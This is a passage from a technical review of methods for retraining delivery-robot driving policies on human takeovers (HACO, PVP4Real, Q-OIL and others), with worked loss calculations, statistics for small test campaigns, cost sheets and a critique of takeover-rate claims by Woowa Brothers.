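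HACO trained for 30,000 steps in about 50 minutes, and a person drove for 8,316 of those steps. The policy then succeeded in 83% of test drives, with an average safety cost of 0.79. SAC, trained for a million steps with a fixed crash penalty, succeeded in 82% with a safety cost of 0.73, so HACO's finished policy was no safer. The human did make training much safer, with about 30 collisions for HACO and about 2,770 for SAC.

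Proxy Value Propagation, or PVP (2023), came from the same research group. Its program pushes the human action's value towards a fixed positive number and the policy action's value towards the negative of that number, whereas HACO only pushes the two values apart.

### How PVP4Real works

Peng and colleagues used PVP4Real (2025), their version for physical robots, to train the delivery robot in the corridor. The method combines three losses.

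The first applies only to takeover steps. It pushes the value of the human action a_h to +1 and that of the policy action a_n to −1:

(Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_n) + 1)².

The second is a *temporal-difference loss*, which ties the value of each step to the value of the next one:

(Q(s, a) − γQ′(s′, a′))².

Here a is the action the robot carried out, s′ is the next situation, a′ is the best action there, and Q′ is a slowly updated copy of the value network. The formula contains no reward, so values of zero everywhere would satisfy it. Everything the program learns about good and bad driving therefore starts from the +1 and −1 labels.

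If the best next action has a value of 1 and γ is 0.99, the present action's target is 0.99. Ten steps before the labelled action, the value is about 0.90. Negative values can spread too, because a program can't try every speed and turning rate to find the best next action, so methods of this kind usually use the policy's own next action as a′. If that action would still turn the robot towards the wall and has a value of −1, the present action's target is −0.99.

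The third loss is the cloning term from HG-DAgger. The value network is trained on only a few of the possible actions, so it may overestimate the value of some. The cloning term keeps the policy close to commands that a person has given.

### One transition with numbers

Suppose the corridor robot is drifting towards the right-hand wall. The policy outputs 1 m/s and a right turn of 20° per second, and the operator commands 0.3 m/s and a left turn of 20° per second. The values, the discount factor and the step size below are invented.

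1. The value network starts with 0.2 for the human action and 0.4 for the policy action, so it prefers the right turn. The first loss is (0.2 − 1)² + (0.4 + 1)² = 0.64 + 1.96 = 2.60.
2. The robot carries out the human action. The best action in the next situation has a value of 0.9, so with γ = 0.99 the target is 0.891. The temporal-difference loss is (0.2 − 0.891)² = 0.48.
3. The program moves each value against the slope of the total loss, with a step size of 0.1. For the human action, the slope is 2(0.2 − 1) + 2(0.2 − 0.891) = −2.98, so its value rises from 0.2 to about 0.50. For the policy action, the slope is 2(0.4 + 1) = 2.8, so its value falls from 0.4 to 0.12.
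4. The program then adjusts the policy. Turning left now has a higher value than turning right, and the cloning term pulls the same way. For a policy with a fixed spread of actions, that term grows with the square of the difference between the commands. Reducing the difference in turning rate from 40° to 20° per second therefore removes three quarters of the turning part of the loss.

In a real network, each update also changes the values of similar situations and actions, so one correction can affect more than one spot in the corridor.

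Peng and colleagues' program updates the policy this way after every driving step. It draws 1,024 steps from the takeovers and 1,024 from the rest of the driving, so takeovers always make up half of the training data.

### The corridor tests

The 15-minute training session contained 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes of supervised driving. Peng and colleagues then ran 20 trials of each sub-task.

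| Sub-task | PVP4Real | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Drive down the empty corridor | 100% | 25% |
| Pass a static obstacle | 85% | 50% |
| Pass a walking person | 90% | 45% |
| Stop for a person who suddenly appears, then drive on | 100% | 60% |

In a second task, the delivery robot followed a person across an empty car park, using a rectangle that marked the person in the camera image. It succeeded in 80% of trials on left curves, 100% on right curves and 85% when the person suddenly stopped. Behaviour cloning achieved 60%, 60% and 45%. A four-legged robot trained in the same way succeeded in every trial, including sharp turns that the person had never made during training. The cloned policy failed all the sharp turns.

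Twenty trials are few, since a robot that fails one time in ten would still pass all 20 about 12% of the time. The larger problem is that, on the physical robots, Peng and colleagues compared their method only with behaviour cloning. It learned from a similar number of human-driven steps, but those steps didn't correct the policy's own mistakes. Weighted copying of the takeovers might have achieved much of the same improvement without a value function.

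In MetaDrive, PVP4Real completed more drives than HACO and Expert Intervention Learning and needed fewer takeovers than PVP. But the supervisor in these tests was a program, which, unlike a person, doesn't get tired or react late. It stepped in whenever it assigned the policy's action a low probability.

It is also unclear how well the method works with a remote operator. Peng and colleagues name delay as a difficulty that most earlier work had not examined, but they report neither a measured delay nor how far the operator was from the robot. They describe the person as accompanying the policy, so the operator probably stood nearby. If a remote operator's commands take effect 0.9 seconds after a mistake appears, a robot moving at 1 m/s will travel another 90 cm before it responds. The corridor results are strong evidence for training with a person near the robot, but they support training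 over a remote link much less.

### Extending a correction to the next moments

A policy that makes a mistake now will often repeat it over the next few steps. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) uses this to learn more from each takeover. The program predicts the vehicle's path over the next second if it repeats its current action, and draws that path on the supervisor's screen. The supervisor takes over if the path leads to a crash. The program then records the human's action as better than the policy's, both in the current situation and in the next four predicted ones.

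For each of these situations, the loss is

−log σ(0.1 × (log π(a_h | s) − log π(a_n | s))),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If the policy considers its own action 20 times as likely as the human one, the loss is 0.85. If it considers them equally likely, the loss is 0.69, and if the human action is 20 times as likely, it is 0.55.

With too few predicted situations, the policy doesn't learn about the most dangerous places, because the supervisor takes over before the vehicle gets there. With too many, the human action no longer suits all of them. A gentle left turn may be appropriate 60 cm from the wall, but at 10 cm the operator would brake. Performance peaked at four steps, or 0.4 seconds. The same length of time would be only two steps on the corridor robot.

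Cai and colleagues compared the methods in MetaDrive with human supervisors and 10,000 training steps each.

| Method | Steps driven by the person | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive Preference Learning | 2,900 | 76% |
| PVP | 4,900 | 46% |
| Intervention-weighted regression | 5,200 | 23% |
| HACO | 6,300 | 11% |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 6,900 | 1% |

HACO's 11% is far below the 83% in Li and colleagues' test, but that test allowed three times as many steps, so the methods' ranking may depend on how long each one is trained. The same research group developed HACO, PVP, PVP4Real and Predictive Preference Learning, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

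The preference loss needs to be combined with the cloning loss. With a trained program as supervisor, the two together achieved 81%, cloning alone 42% and preferences alone 4%. Predicting the path with a simple motion formula that assumed all other road users stood still worked almost as well as using the full simulator (78%). This is encouraging for robots with a small onboard computer, although the assumption is poor among pedestrians. All the tests were in simulation. On a real remote link, the predicted path might also help the operator compensate for the delay, provided it starts from the robot's current position rather than the one in the delayed image.

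### When the operator's correction is poor

Most of these methods assume that the human action is right, but the Q-OIL study of a simulated robot arm gives reason to doubt this. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the human action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, and that about 30% of takeovers moved the robot farther from success. After a human correction, the robot needed on average 3.16 times as many steps to finish as after the best action. The ratio was 1.91 when people demonstrated the task from the start.

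The program that rated the actions may have underrated people who solved the task differently, for instance by grasping an object from the other side. A joystick driver who only has to steer away from a wall probably does better than someone guiding a robot arm, but delayed video and a narrow view make it harder for a remote driver to make good corrections.

Q-OIL therefore uses takeovers as hints about what to try. The robot learns from an ordinary task reward plus a small bonus for each takeover step. With a single value function, a bonus of 0.1 and γ = 0.99 would raise the value of the step before the takeover by up to 0.099, although that step may contain the mistake that made the person take over. Teegavarapu and colleagues prevent this with two value functions. One includes the bonus and guides the policy. The other excludes it and supplies the value of the next step in both calculations,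 so the bonus raises the value of takeover steps only.

On two tasks with a physical two-armed robot, Q-OIL completed 50% and 70% of attempts, while a method that combined copying with reinforcement learning completed 0% and 30%. In simulation, copying methods such as HG-DAgger were competitive when the supervisor was perfect, but Q-OIL stayed ahead as the corrections got worse. None of these tests involved driving, but the idea should carry over to a delivery robot that can measure its own progress and collisions.

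### Late takeovers on the road

Drivers also step in too late, and a policy that copies them learns to react late. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) address this with 11,162 takeover recordings from cars in three Chinese cities. They take the path the driver steered after taking over and move it to where the car was 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 seconds before the takeover, as though the driver had reacted then.

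A shifted path isn't always drivable. If the corridor operator turned left just after a pillar, the same turn made a metre earlier would hit the pillar. Some of the shifted paths in the road recordings left the drivable area. The program therefore also generates 128 candidates from the driving model's own plans, and a second network learns to score all of them. Paths that resemble good driving score high, and the recorded path scores lower if a takeover followed within six seconds. The program replaces the recorded path only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if another path scores clearly higher. It did so in about 34% of cases.

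Ren and colleagues tested the retrained model on 587 difficult scenes reconstructed from real recordings. The original model succeeded in 70.9% of them, a model that copied the recorded driving in 75.3%, and their model in 81.6%. Direct copying made the model slightly worse when other cars cut in. Replacing the recorded path whenever another scored higher, however slightly, reduced their model's success rate to 79.4%. With only the half-second shift, the model succeeded in about 75% of scenes.

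The other cars in these scenes repeated their recorded movements whatever the test car did, and the retrained model was not tested on the road. The method also needs far more data than a small robot company is likely to have. But the first step, shifting a correction earlier and checking that the path is still clear, would work with a few dozen takeovers and a map.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, use a different method to make the driving model react earlier. Their model writes a short description of what to do before it outputs a path. They train it to write a warning, such as an instruction to stop to avoid a collision, for the last second before each takeover. This raised the average time to collision from 7.5 to 8.0 seconds in the simulator CARLA. The "expert" who took over was a program with exact knowledge of the simulated traffic, so the result doesn't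 show how well the method works when a human expert makes errors.

### Adding a correction to a fixed policy

Training a small second network to correct the policy's output avoids retraining the policy itself. If the policy turns right at 10° per second and the operator turns left at 15° per second, the correction to learn is 25° per second to the left. TRANSIC (2024), a method for moving policies from simulation to real robots, computes one such correction per takeover from the robot's state before and after it. It trains the second network on these corrections in batches between runs.

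In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) update the correction while the operator is still working. They warn that if the small correction network receives the policy's action as an input, it can learn to subtract that action and produce the operator's whole command by itself. It would then have to learn the entire task from a few takeovers, without using the old policy's skill. Their network therefore receives the camera images, the robot's state and the size of the policy's proposed movement, but not its direction.

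A robot arm used the method to insert three types of plug, with ten trials for each type. Two hours of takeovers raised the success rate from 10% to 53%, while HG-DAgger reached 20% with the same amount of human work. In a simulated task, the correction raised success from 57.5% to 95%, but feeding the policy's action to the network lowered success to 40%.

Adding a learned correction to the old policy's output looks attractive when that policy already drives well in simulation. Training also pushes the correction towards zero wherever the operator hasn't taken over, so the old policy should keep control in familiar places. But the old policy's safety tests don't cover the combined output, and even a small correction could steer the robot off a kerb.

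### Replacing some of the takeovers

A program can also do some of the operator's work. *UniIntervene++* describes an agent that repeatedly chooses among three controllers for a robot arm: the policy that is still learning, a program that returns the arm to the path of a successful demonstration, and a set of hand-written movements. The agent learns from the task reward, minus a penalty for using either of the last two.

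Across five tasks on one physical arm, a person controlled 0.77% of the steps, compared with 54% under the older system HIL-SERL. The average success rate rose from 83.7% to 89.7%.

On a driving robot, the helpers could be a path-following program and a routine that backs away from a wall. They would suit a stalled robot better than one in a crowd, because a recorded path doesn't help much when people are standing on it. The results on the arm are little evidence of whether an agent would notice a child stepping out from behind a parked car.

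The methods differ widely in how close their tests came to a small driving robot:

| Method | Main tests |
|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Vehicle on a straight road |
| Expert Intervention Learning | Small racing robot |
| HACO, PVP, Predictive Preference Learning | Mainly simulated cars |
| PVP4Real | Physical delivery robot and four-legged robot |
| Q-OIL | Simulated and physical robot arms |
| Shifted corrections | Recordings from real cars, tests in reconstructed scenes |
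| Warnings before takeovers | Simulated cars |
| Corrections to a fixed policy | Simulated and physical robot arms |
| UniIntervene++ | Physical robot arm |

### Slow driving copied from rescues

Operators usually slow down when they rescue a robot, so the policy may learn to drive slowly everywhere. Li and colleagues saw this with HACO, whose cars drove slowly and often gave way at intersections.

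Giving the takeovers more weight can make the problem worse. Suppose the operator always drives at 0.3 m/s during takeovers, the speed in the rest of the training data is 1 m/s, and the policy can't tell the two situations apart. If takeovers make up 5% of each batch, a policy trained to copy the data with a squared-error loss learns to drive at about 0.97 m/s. At 50%, the speed falls to 0.65 m/s.

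Guo and colleagues' remedy is to copy the operator's path but not the speed. At 0.3 m/s, the operator moves the robot 6 cm per step, while the policy would have moved it 20 cm. The training program therefore uses the point 20 cm along the operator's path as the target for a single step. In their simulated arm task, the policy succeeded in 95% of trials with this change and 77.5% without it.

On a sidewalk, the operator may have taken over specifically to slow the robot down. Restoring the policy's speed makes sense after the operator has freed a stuck robot, but not when a person was close by. The program can use the reason codes in the log to separate these cases. Adding some ordinary human driving at normal speed also helps, since it shows the policy where caution is unnecessary.

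### Forgetting what the policy learned in simulation

Takeovers cover a few difficult places, and a policy that trains only on them can lose skills it needs elsewhere. Gao and colleagues varied the share of takeover data during retraining. The best mix was 20% takeovers and 80% original data, which raised the driving score from 84.8 to 87.3. The score fell steadily as the share of takeovers rose further, and was lowest with takeovers alone.

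The best share for a small robot may be different, but the remedy is easy to apply if the policy comes from a simulator. Engineers can run the old policy there, store its observations and actions, and mix these steps with the takeovers. They should leave out simulated runs that ended in a collision, or the new policy will learn from those too. Another option is to penalise changes to important weights, as Josifovski and colleagues did on a robot arm. Ren and colleagues retrained only the part of their model that plans the path.

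The copying, value and preference losses described here don't cap the expected safety cost, so retraining can push a policy over a safety limit it used to meet. Engineers should rerun the old simulator tests on the new policy before it drives the robot. If the policy crashes in 12% of simulated episodes and the limit is 10%, for example, it needs more simulator data or another round of training that enforces the limit.

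### Relying on rescue

A policy that learns from takeovers can learn to cause them. When Li and colleagues removed HACO's penalty for needing the human to take over, the car drove straight towards the edge of the road and failed all of its test drives.

Only takeover steps get a high value directly. Other steps get a share of that value that shrinks with distance from the takeover, to about 60% at 50 steps if γ is 0.99. Safe driving in the middle of the road, far from any takeover, therefore gets a lower value than driving to the edge, where the human will step in.

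HACO counteracts this by penalizing the first step of a takeover, and Q-OIL uses a second value function to keep the bonus from reaching the steps before the takeover. PVP4Real has no such penalty and relies on the −1 label and the cloning term, which may not be enough if takeovers often start late.

The policy needs regular runs without help, whatever the retraining method. The agent in *UniIntervene++* sets aside periods when the learning policy must act alone, and lengthens them after repeated successes. A delivery robot can have similar periods in an enclosed area with soft barriers. On a sidewalk, the operator must still prevent collisions, so the engineers should check whether the robot approaches walls and kerbs more often after retraining.

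### Penalising the wrong action

The policy may already be correcting its mistake when a takeover begins. In the sunlight example from the log, the policy and the operator were both turning left at step 7. Without alignment, PVP4Real would label the same left turn +1 as the human action and −1 as the policy action. The loss (Q − 1)² + (Q + 1)² is smallest at Q = 0, so the two labels cancel out. The right turns that caused the trouble would get no label.

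A fixed penalty for every takeover works worse than the cosine cost. When Li and colleagues applied a penalty of 1 for each takeover, regardless of what the policy was doing, the trained car stayed at its starting point. The cosine cost avoids much of this problem because it is close to zero when the policy and the human agree, but it still doesn't identify the earlier mistake that led to the takeover.

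Retraining the policy on takeovers requires each human action to be aligned with the step the operator was responding to. This is easy to do after the drive. A program that learns during the drive can hold each step for about a second, which is five steps on the corridor robot, and label it once the operator's response arrives.

### Choosing a method

The table gives a reasonable choice to try first in common situations, but it rests partly on results from robot arms and simulated cars.

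| Situation | First choice | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| No usable policy and only minutes of driving | PVP4Real | A skilled operator beside the robot, in an enclosed area |
| A good simulator policy and up to a few hours of driving with takeovers | Weighted copying mixed with simulator data | The operator drives better than the policy |
| A policy that is hard or expensive to retrain | A small correction network | The mistakes occur in recognisable situations |
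| Operators of uneven skill | Q-OIL | The robot can measure progress and collisions |
| Thousands of takeovers from a fleet | Shifted corrections with a learned score | Good test scenes and enough computing power |

Engineers can easily check the operator's skill in advance by having them drive the whole corridor 20 times over the same remote link and comparing their contacts and times with the policy's. If the operator hits the wall more often than the policy does, copying the takeovers is likely to make the robot drive worse.

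Whether the policy learns during or after the drive also matters. PVP4Real changes the policy five times a second, so the robot is always driving with a version that nobody has tested. That is acceptable in a closed corridor with an attentive person nearby. For a 45 kg robot among pedestrians, retraining between drives is safer, and the new version can then go through the first-drive stages again.

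For the corridor robot, the simulator policy is already good and the operator steers well, so weighted copying is the natural first method. Suppose the robot needs one takeover per 100 m and each takeover lasts 15 steps. Collecting 40 takeovers then takes 4 km of driving, or a little over an hour at 1 m/s, and yields 600 human-driven steps. The engineers align the commands, set eight takeovers aside for testing, and train on batches with 20 takeover steps for every 80 from the simulator. If the retrained policy still turns right in the sunlight, they can add the value losses from PVP4Real without more driving, because the log already contains the actions that the operator interrupted.

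## Testing the robot and counting the cost

A retrained policy must be tested again, and each run takes someone's time. Most of the physical tests described so far had 5 to 30 runs. A test of that size can identify a bad policy but provides little evidence of how well a good one performs.

### What a few trials can show

If a robot fails in a share p of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. PVP4Real completed 20 out of 20 runs without a failure in the empty corridor. The limit for that result is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%, so a robot that fails about one run in seven could also have achieved it.

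| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Driving time at 3 minutes a run |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 15 minutes |
| 20 | 14% | 1 hour |
| 59 | 5% | 3 hours |
| 299 | 1% | 15 hours |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 150 hours |

If a robot completes 20 or more runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of runs. The same rule works for distance, so a fleet needs to drive about 3,000 km without a collision to show, with 95% confidence, that it has fewer than one per 1,000 km. One robot driving non-stop at 1.5 m/s would take about 23 days to cover that distance.

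A good robot can easily fail such a test. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, it has only a 22% chance of finishing 299 runs without a failure. Engineers can allow one failure instead, but then they need 473 runs, or almost 24 hours of driving.

When some runs fail, an *exact interval* gives the range of success rates that fit the result. Wheeled Lab's camera policy succeeded in 3 of 5 trials with altered training images and in 0 of 5 without them. For 3 of 5, the 95% interval is 15% to 95%. If the true success rate were 15%, three or more successes would occur only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 95%, three or fewer would occur only about 2.5% of the time. For 0 of 5, the interval is 0% to 52%.

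The overlap between the two intervals doesn't settle whether the policies differ. A direct test is to calculate how often chance alone would put all three successes in the same group of five. That would happen one time in six, so these trials are only weak evidence that altering the images helped.

### Repeated runs on one course

All of these calculations assume that runs are independent, but repeated runs on one course are not, because the floor, light and obstacles stay the same. In the F1Tenth comparison by Hamilton and colleagues, two policies crashed before the end of the first turn in all ten runs, but those ten crashes are closer to one observation than to ten.

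Runs without a crash can mislead in the same way. Suppose the corridor robot always crashes when low sunlight shines in, which happens on one day in ten. If engineers do all 299 runs on a single day, they have a 90% chance of seeing no crash, even though the robot will crash on 10% of its working days.

Statisticians use a *design effect* to estimate how much information is lost by repeating runs on the same course. If each course has m runs and the results within a course have a correlation of ρ, then n runs are equivalent to about n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 300 runs are equivalent to about 31 independent runs if there are 30 on each of ten courses, and about 188 if there are three on each of 100 courses. Moving the boxes, changing the time of day or finding another corridor is usually better than repeating a run.

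### A cost sheet for one test campaign

The cost sheet below covers 299 runs of three minutes each. The prices, including $40 an hour for staff time, are invented, and an engineer should replace them with local ones. The small car drives in a closed hall with one person present. The delivery robot drives on a sidewalk with a remote operator and a second person walking beside it.

| Item | Small car in a hall | Delivery robot on a sidewalk |
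|---|---|---|
| Staff time while driving | $600 (15 hours) | $1,200 (30 hours) |
| Resets between runs | $200 (1 minute each) | $1,200 (3 minutes each, two people) |
| Charging and setting up | $80 (20 battery changes) | $400 (1 hour a day, two people) |
| Repairs | $360 (4 hours and $200 of parts) | $700 (5 hours and $500 of parts) |
| Space | $300 (3 days) | $1,000 (permits and barriers for 5 days) |
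| Total | $1,540 | $4,500 |

Staff time makes up about two thirds of each total. On the sidewalk, returning the robot to the start costs as much as the test drives, so a circular route would be an easy way to save money.

Repeating the tests for each new policy version is the largest cost. Testing ten versions in full would cost $15,400 for the small car, about four times the price of an F1Tenth, and $45,000 for the delivery robot. If engineers fully test only the version they intend to use and give the other nine a short test of 30 runs each, the totals drop to roughly $2,900 and $8,600. The short tests can rule out bad versions, but they can't show that a version is safe.

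### What a failed delivery costs

The cost sheet covers testing, but a bad policy also costs money when it drives the robot. Kim and colleagues built the CostNav benchmark to estimate that cost for a Segway delivery robot. CostNav takes prices from company filings, injury reports and published delivery fees, and applies them to what happens in a simulated street.

For each delivery, the benchmark multiplies the fee by the share of deliveries that arrive on time and intact. It then subtracts the costs of electricity, repairs, refunds, injuries to pedestrians and damage to property. The number of deliveries needed to recover the purchase price and other upfront costs is

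upfront costs / (revenue per delivery − operating cost per delivery).

The researchers tested seven driving programs in 100 simulated deliveries each. All seven lost money per delivery, so no number of deliveries would let them break even. This table shows four of them. CANVAS, ViNT and NavDP are learned policies, and Nav2 is a conventional planning program that uses lidar and, in this version, GPS.

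| Program | On time and intact | Food spoiled | Too late | Needed a physical rescue | Pedestrian injury cost per run | Loss per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CANVAS | 70 | 10 | 0 | 20 | $14.38 | $28.40 |
| Nav2 with GPS | 46 | 29 | 3 | 22 | $20.58 | $37.34 |
| ViNT | 10 | 0 | 54 | 36 | $29.89 | $50.52 |
| NavDP | 0 | 0 | 91 | 9 | $9.30 | $15.75 |

With 100 runs each, CANVAS was clearly on time more often than Nav2. The exact confidence intervals for the share of runs on time are 60% to 79% for CANVAS and 36% to 56% for Nav2. NavDP had the smallest loss because it hardly moved.

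CANVAS's injury cost of $14.38 per run is almost as much as the cost sheet's $15 for a sidewalk test run. A small car in an empty hall has no injury cost, which is the best financial argument for testing there first. On the sidewalk, the injury cost helps to justify paying a second person to walk beside the robot. Rescues cost less than injuries. If each of CANVAS's 20 rescues took two people ten minutes, they would add about $270 to 100 test runs, or $2.70 per run.

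The injury cost estimates are rough. Kim and colleagues base them on the change of speed in a collision, using crash data from heavier vehicles and adjusting for weight. For all seven programs, the injury cost is $35 to $36 for each metre per second of average speed change, so it seems to depend on little else. Even without any injury cost, CANVAS would lose about $14 per run.

The operating costs also exclude wages for remote operators. The simulated runs lasted less than two minutes on average, so at $40 an hour, one operator per robot would add about $1 to each run. A real delivery may take half an hour, which would add $20 in wages with one operator per robot, or $1 with one operator for 20 robots.

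### Comparing policies with fewer runs

Engineers often only need to know whether a new policy is better than the old one. They can find out with fewer trials by using a *paired comparison*, which runs both policies on the same layouts. Suppose they arrange the boxes in 40 ways, and both policies succeed on 30 layouts, both fail on two, and only the new policy succeeds on the other eight. If the policies were equally good, all eight differences would favour the same policy only 0.8% of the time. An analysis that ignored the pairing and compared 38 successes in 40 with 30 in 40 would put the chance of a difference at least this large at 2.5%.

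When engineers compare two policies in paired runs, they should alternate which goes first so that the same one doesn't always get the fuller battery. This comparison doesn't show whether the better policy is safe enough.

Engineers can save more time by ending a test that allows no failures at the first failure. A policy that fails in 10% of runs then takes about ten runs to reject instead of 299. They have to set the stopping rule in advance, though. If they plan 299 runs, see one failure and only then decide to continue to 473, the chance of approving a robot with a 1% failure rate rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

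Restarting the count after each failure makes an unsafe policy more likely to pass. A robot that crashes in 10% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing the 29 clean runs suggested for its first drives. If the engineers keep restarting the count without changing the policy, it has a 38% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Repeated checks also distort comparisons between policies. An engineer who checks the results five times, and stops as soon as the difference looks significant at the 5% level, will find a difference between two equal policies about 14% of the time. *Sequential tests* correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each check.

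Engineers find faults faster when they seek out hard cases. Suppose the robot fails in 20% of runs in low sunlight and 0.1% of other runs, and 5% of its runs are in low sunlight. Its overall failure rate is 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 0.1%, or about 1.1%. The engineers would expect about one failure in 100 runs with the usual mix of conditions, but ten in 50 runs in low sunlight.

The engineers can then calculate the overall rate by weighting the rate in each condition by how often that condition occurs. The weights must come from records of real trips, and an error in them causes an error in the overall rate. The method also misses conditions that nobody thought to test.

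The two bus shelter crashes in Chicago are an example of such a condition. In a news article republished by GRASP Lab, Vijay Kumar, dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, says that dirt and snow make glass easier for a robot to detect, and that rain can wash it clear. A test list written in winter might have included bus shelters and still missed the problem of clean glass.

### Test tracks that reset themselves

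Judging by the cost sheet, a track that doesn't need a person to reset the car would probably save a lot of money. *Miniature Autonomous Vehicle Environment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Pareigis, Riege and Tiedemann) describes one at a scale of 1:87, with streets, junctions, houses and a hill. Two overhead cameras track the car, which steers using its own front camera. When the car leaves its lane or gets stuck, a program backs it away from any obstacle and drives it to the nearest point on the correct path. Other miniature cars follow magnets under the road and serve as traffic.

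The researchers trained a policy to imitate a path-following program and ran it for 5,000 steps per manoeuvre, on the track and in a simulated copy of it. The table shows the average distance from the ideal line.

| Manoeuvre | Physical track | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 13.6 mm | 13.5 mm |
| Right turn | 9.6 mm | 11.7 mm |
| Left turn | 14.3 mm | 17.3 mm |

The real and simulated cars' averages match closely, and the real car did slightly better in turns. But when told to go straight or turn left, the real car struggled on right-hand bends and sometimes left the lane, which the simulated car never did. An engineer who compared only the averages would overrate the simulator, because reproducing failures matters more for safety tests.

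An automated track also has limited uses. The car drives at a fixed 0.5 m/s and is so light that crashes rarely matter, so the track can't test braking distances or grip for a 45 kg robot. Even thousands of steps on one model landscape come from repeated passes over the same course.

### Using a simulator to predict real results

Testing a trained policy in a second simulator might reveal failures early. Duckietown's *Sim-to-Sim-to-Real Transfer for Small Autonomous Vehicles* summarises a project by Jurriaan Buitenweg and Cynthia Liem that tested this idea. They trained policies in the detailed simulator CARLA, tested them in a simpler simulator of the Duckietown model town, and ran them on a physical Duckiebot.

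The simpler simulator gave a useful estimate of real driving, but not one reliable enough to replace tests on the robot. Training in the simple simulator and testing in CARLA worked much less well. The summary gives no figures, so it doesn't show how far off the predictions were. A cautious approach would be to reject policies that fail in the second simulator and test the rest on the robot.

Kim and colleagues also checked their simulator against a physical Segway robot on an outdoor route. The share of deliveries that arrived on time and intact was close to the share in simulation. This is encouraging, but it covers only one policy on one route. It is also weaker evidence about collisions, because two robots can have the same delivery success rate even if one hits more people.

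Woowa Brothers, which runs the South Korean delivery service Baemin, shortened its outdoor robot test period by 40% by training on data from real streets and checking new software on virtual roads, according to 류 (2026), in *배민 배달로봇 '딜리', AI로 골목길 배우고 가상도로서 실력 검증*. A shorter test period is an improvement only if the robots don't have more accidents afterwards.

Engineers can also combine many simulated runs with a few real ones in a single estimate. Statisticians call one such method *prediction-powered inference*, and robotics researchers have begun to apply it to hardware tests. Here is an example with invented numbers:

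1. The robot fails in 4% of 10,000 simulated runs.
2. The engineers run 100 layouts both in the simulator and on the robot. The robot fails on nine of them and the simulated robot on five, so the simulator is too optimistic by 4 percentage points.
3. They add this correction to the large simulated result and estimate a real failure rate of 8%.

The value of the simulated runs depends on whether the simulated and real robots fail on the same layouts. If four of the failures coincide, the standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) is 2.4 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for the 100 real runs alone. Reaching that precision without the simulator would take about 140 real runs, so 10,000 simulated runs save only about 40 real ones. If none of the failures coincide, the standard error rises to 3.7 points, and the engineers would do better to ignore the simulator. Refined versions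 of this method give the simulator less weight when it predicts poorly.

### Takeover rate as a measure of safety

Of the data robots produce while making deliveries, companies most like to publish the takeover rate, which is easy to count and directly affects wages. The rate falls when the policy improves, but it can also fall for other reasons.

Suppose a policy makes one dangerous mistake per kilometre. An alert operator catches nine out of ten, giving 0.9 takeovers and 0.1 collisions per kilometre. If a tired operator catches half, takeovers fall by 44%, to 0.5 per kilometre, while collisions rise fivefold. *AURA* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) lists fatigue and safety concerns among the drawbacks of continuous human operation, so missed mistakes due to tiredness are a realistic worry.

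Easier routes have a similar effect. A company that adds a quiet suburb to its service area will see a lower average rate, even if the robots drive no better downtown.

The rules for when an operator steps in can matter even more. In 2022, Serve Robotics required an operator to monitor and assist the robot at every intersection, according to the AI Incident Database. Operators also took over if the robot couldn't get around an obstacle within 30 seconds. Under the intersection rule, a robot that crosses ten intersections needs ten interventions however well it drives, and dropping the rule would immediately eliminate most of them. In the incident the database describes, an operator paused at police tape, then drove the robot past it when bystanders lifted the tape. Serve's chief executive said the robot would never have crossed by itself.

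The reported size of an improvement also depends on the measure used. According to He and colleagues, FlowPilot's intervention rate fell by 40.0% after retraining on takeovers, while a normalised version of the rate fell by 52.1%.

To measure a policy by its takeover rate, an engineer can test each version on the same routes, under the same rules and with rested operators. It also helps to separate takeovers that the robot requested from those that the operator started. Reviewing random stretches of video gives some idea of what the operators missed. If reviewers find no unnoticed danger in 200 randomly chosen minutes, minutes with unnoticed danger probably make up less than 1.5% of the driving.

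### Woowa Brothers' 99.2%

Woowa's robots deliver groceries from a store in Seoul's Gangnam district. *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026) reports that the robots covered 99.2% of their *distance* without human intervention, although its headline refers to journeys. Kim Byung-oh, head of Woowa's robotics lab, also speaks of distance.

Even when humans control the robot for only a small share of the distance, most deliveries may need help. If an operator steers for 12 m in each takeover and 0.8% of the distance is under human control, there is one takeover every 1.5 km on average. If a delivery is 1.5 km long and takeovers happen at random, only about 37% of deliveries need no help. The share of distance also understates the operator's time. At 0.3 m/s, those 12 m take 40 seconds, which is about 4% of the trip if the robot otherwise drives at 1.5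 m/s. Distance also leaves out the time the robot spends waiting for an operator.

The robots now drive more than 7,000 km a month, so the remaining 0.8% is about 56 km. This equals the service's total monthly distance when it began in February 2025.

Lee also reports that interventions per delivery have fallen to about one-eighth of the initial level. The average distance per order rose by 17% over much of the same period, so the fall per kilometre is probably a little larger. Better driving very likely explains some of the improvement, but several other things changed as well, and the company gives neither the initial nor the current number of interventions.

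Most importantly, operators no longer watch every robot constantly. The monitoring system now gives them a task only when it flags a robot as needing help. This removes every takeover that an attentive operator would have started after seeing a mistake the robot hadn't detected. The robots also changed in August 2026, when the company introduced a lighter model with a top speed of 15 km/h (Ko, 2026, *Woowa Brothers unveils smarter, faster delivery robot*). Kim said in an interview that it has an additional rear camera and better sensors (전, 2026, *2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다*). He put the share of autonomous driving at about 99% then too, so the recent gain may be small.

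Lee's article contains no collision figures, so the 99.2% doesn't show how often the robots hit something or how long they stood still waiting for help.

### Serve Robotics' one-third cut

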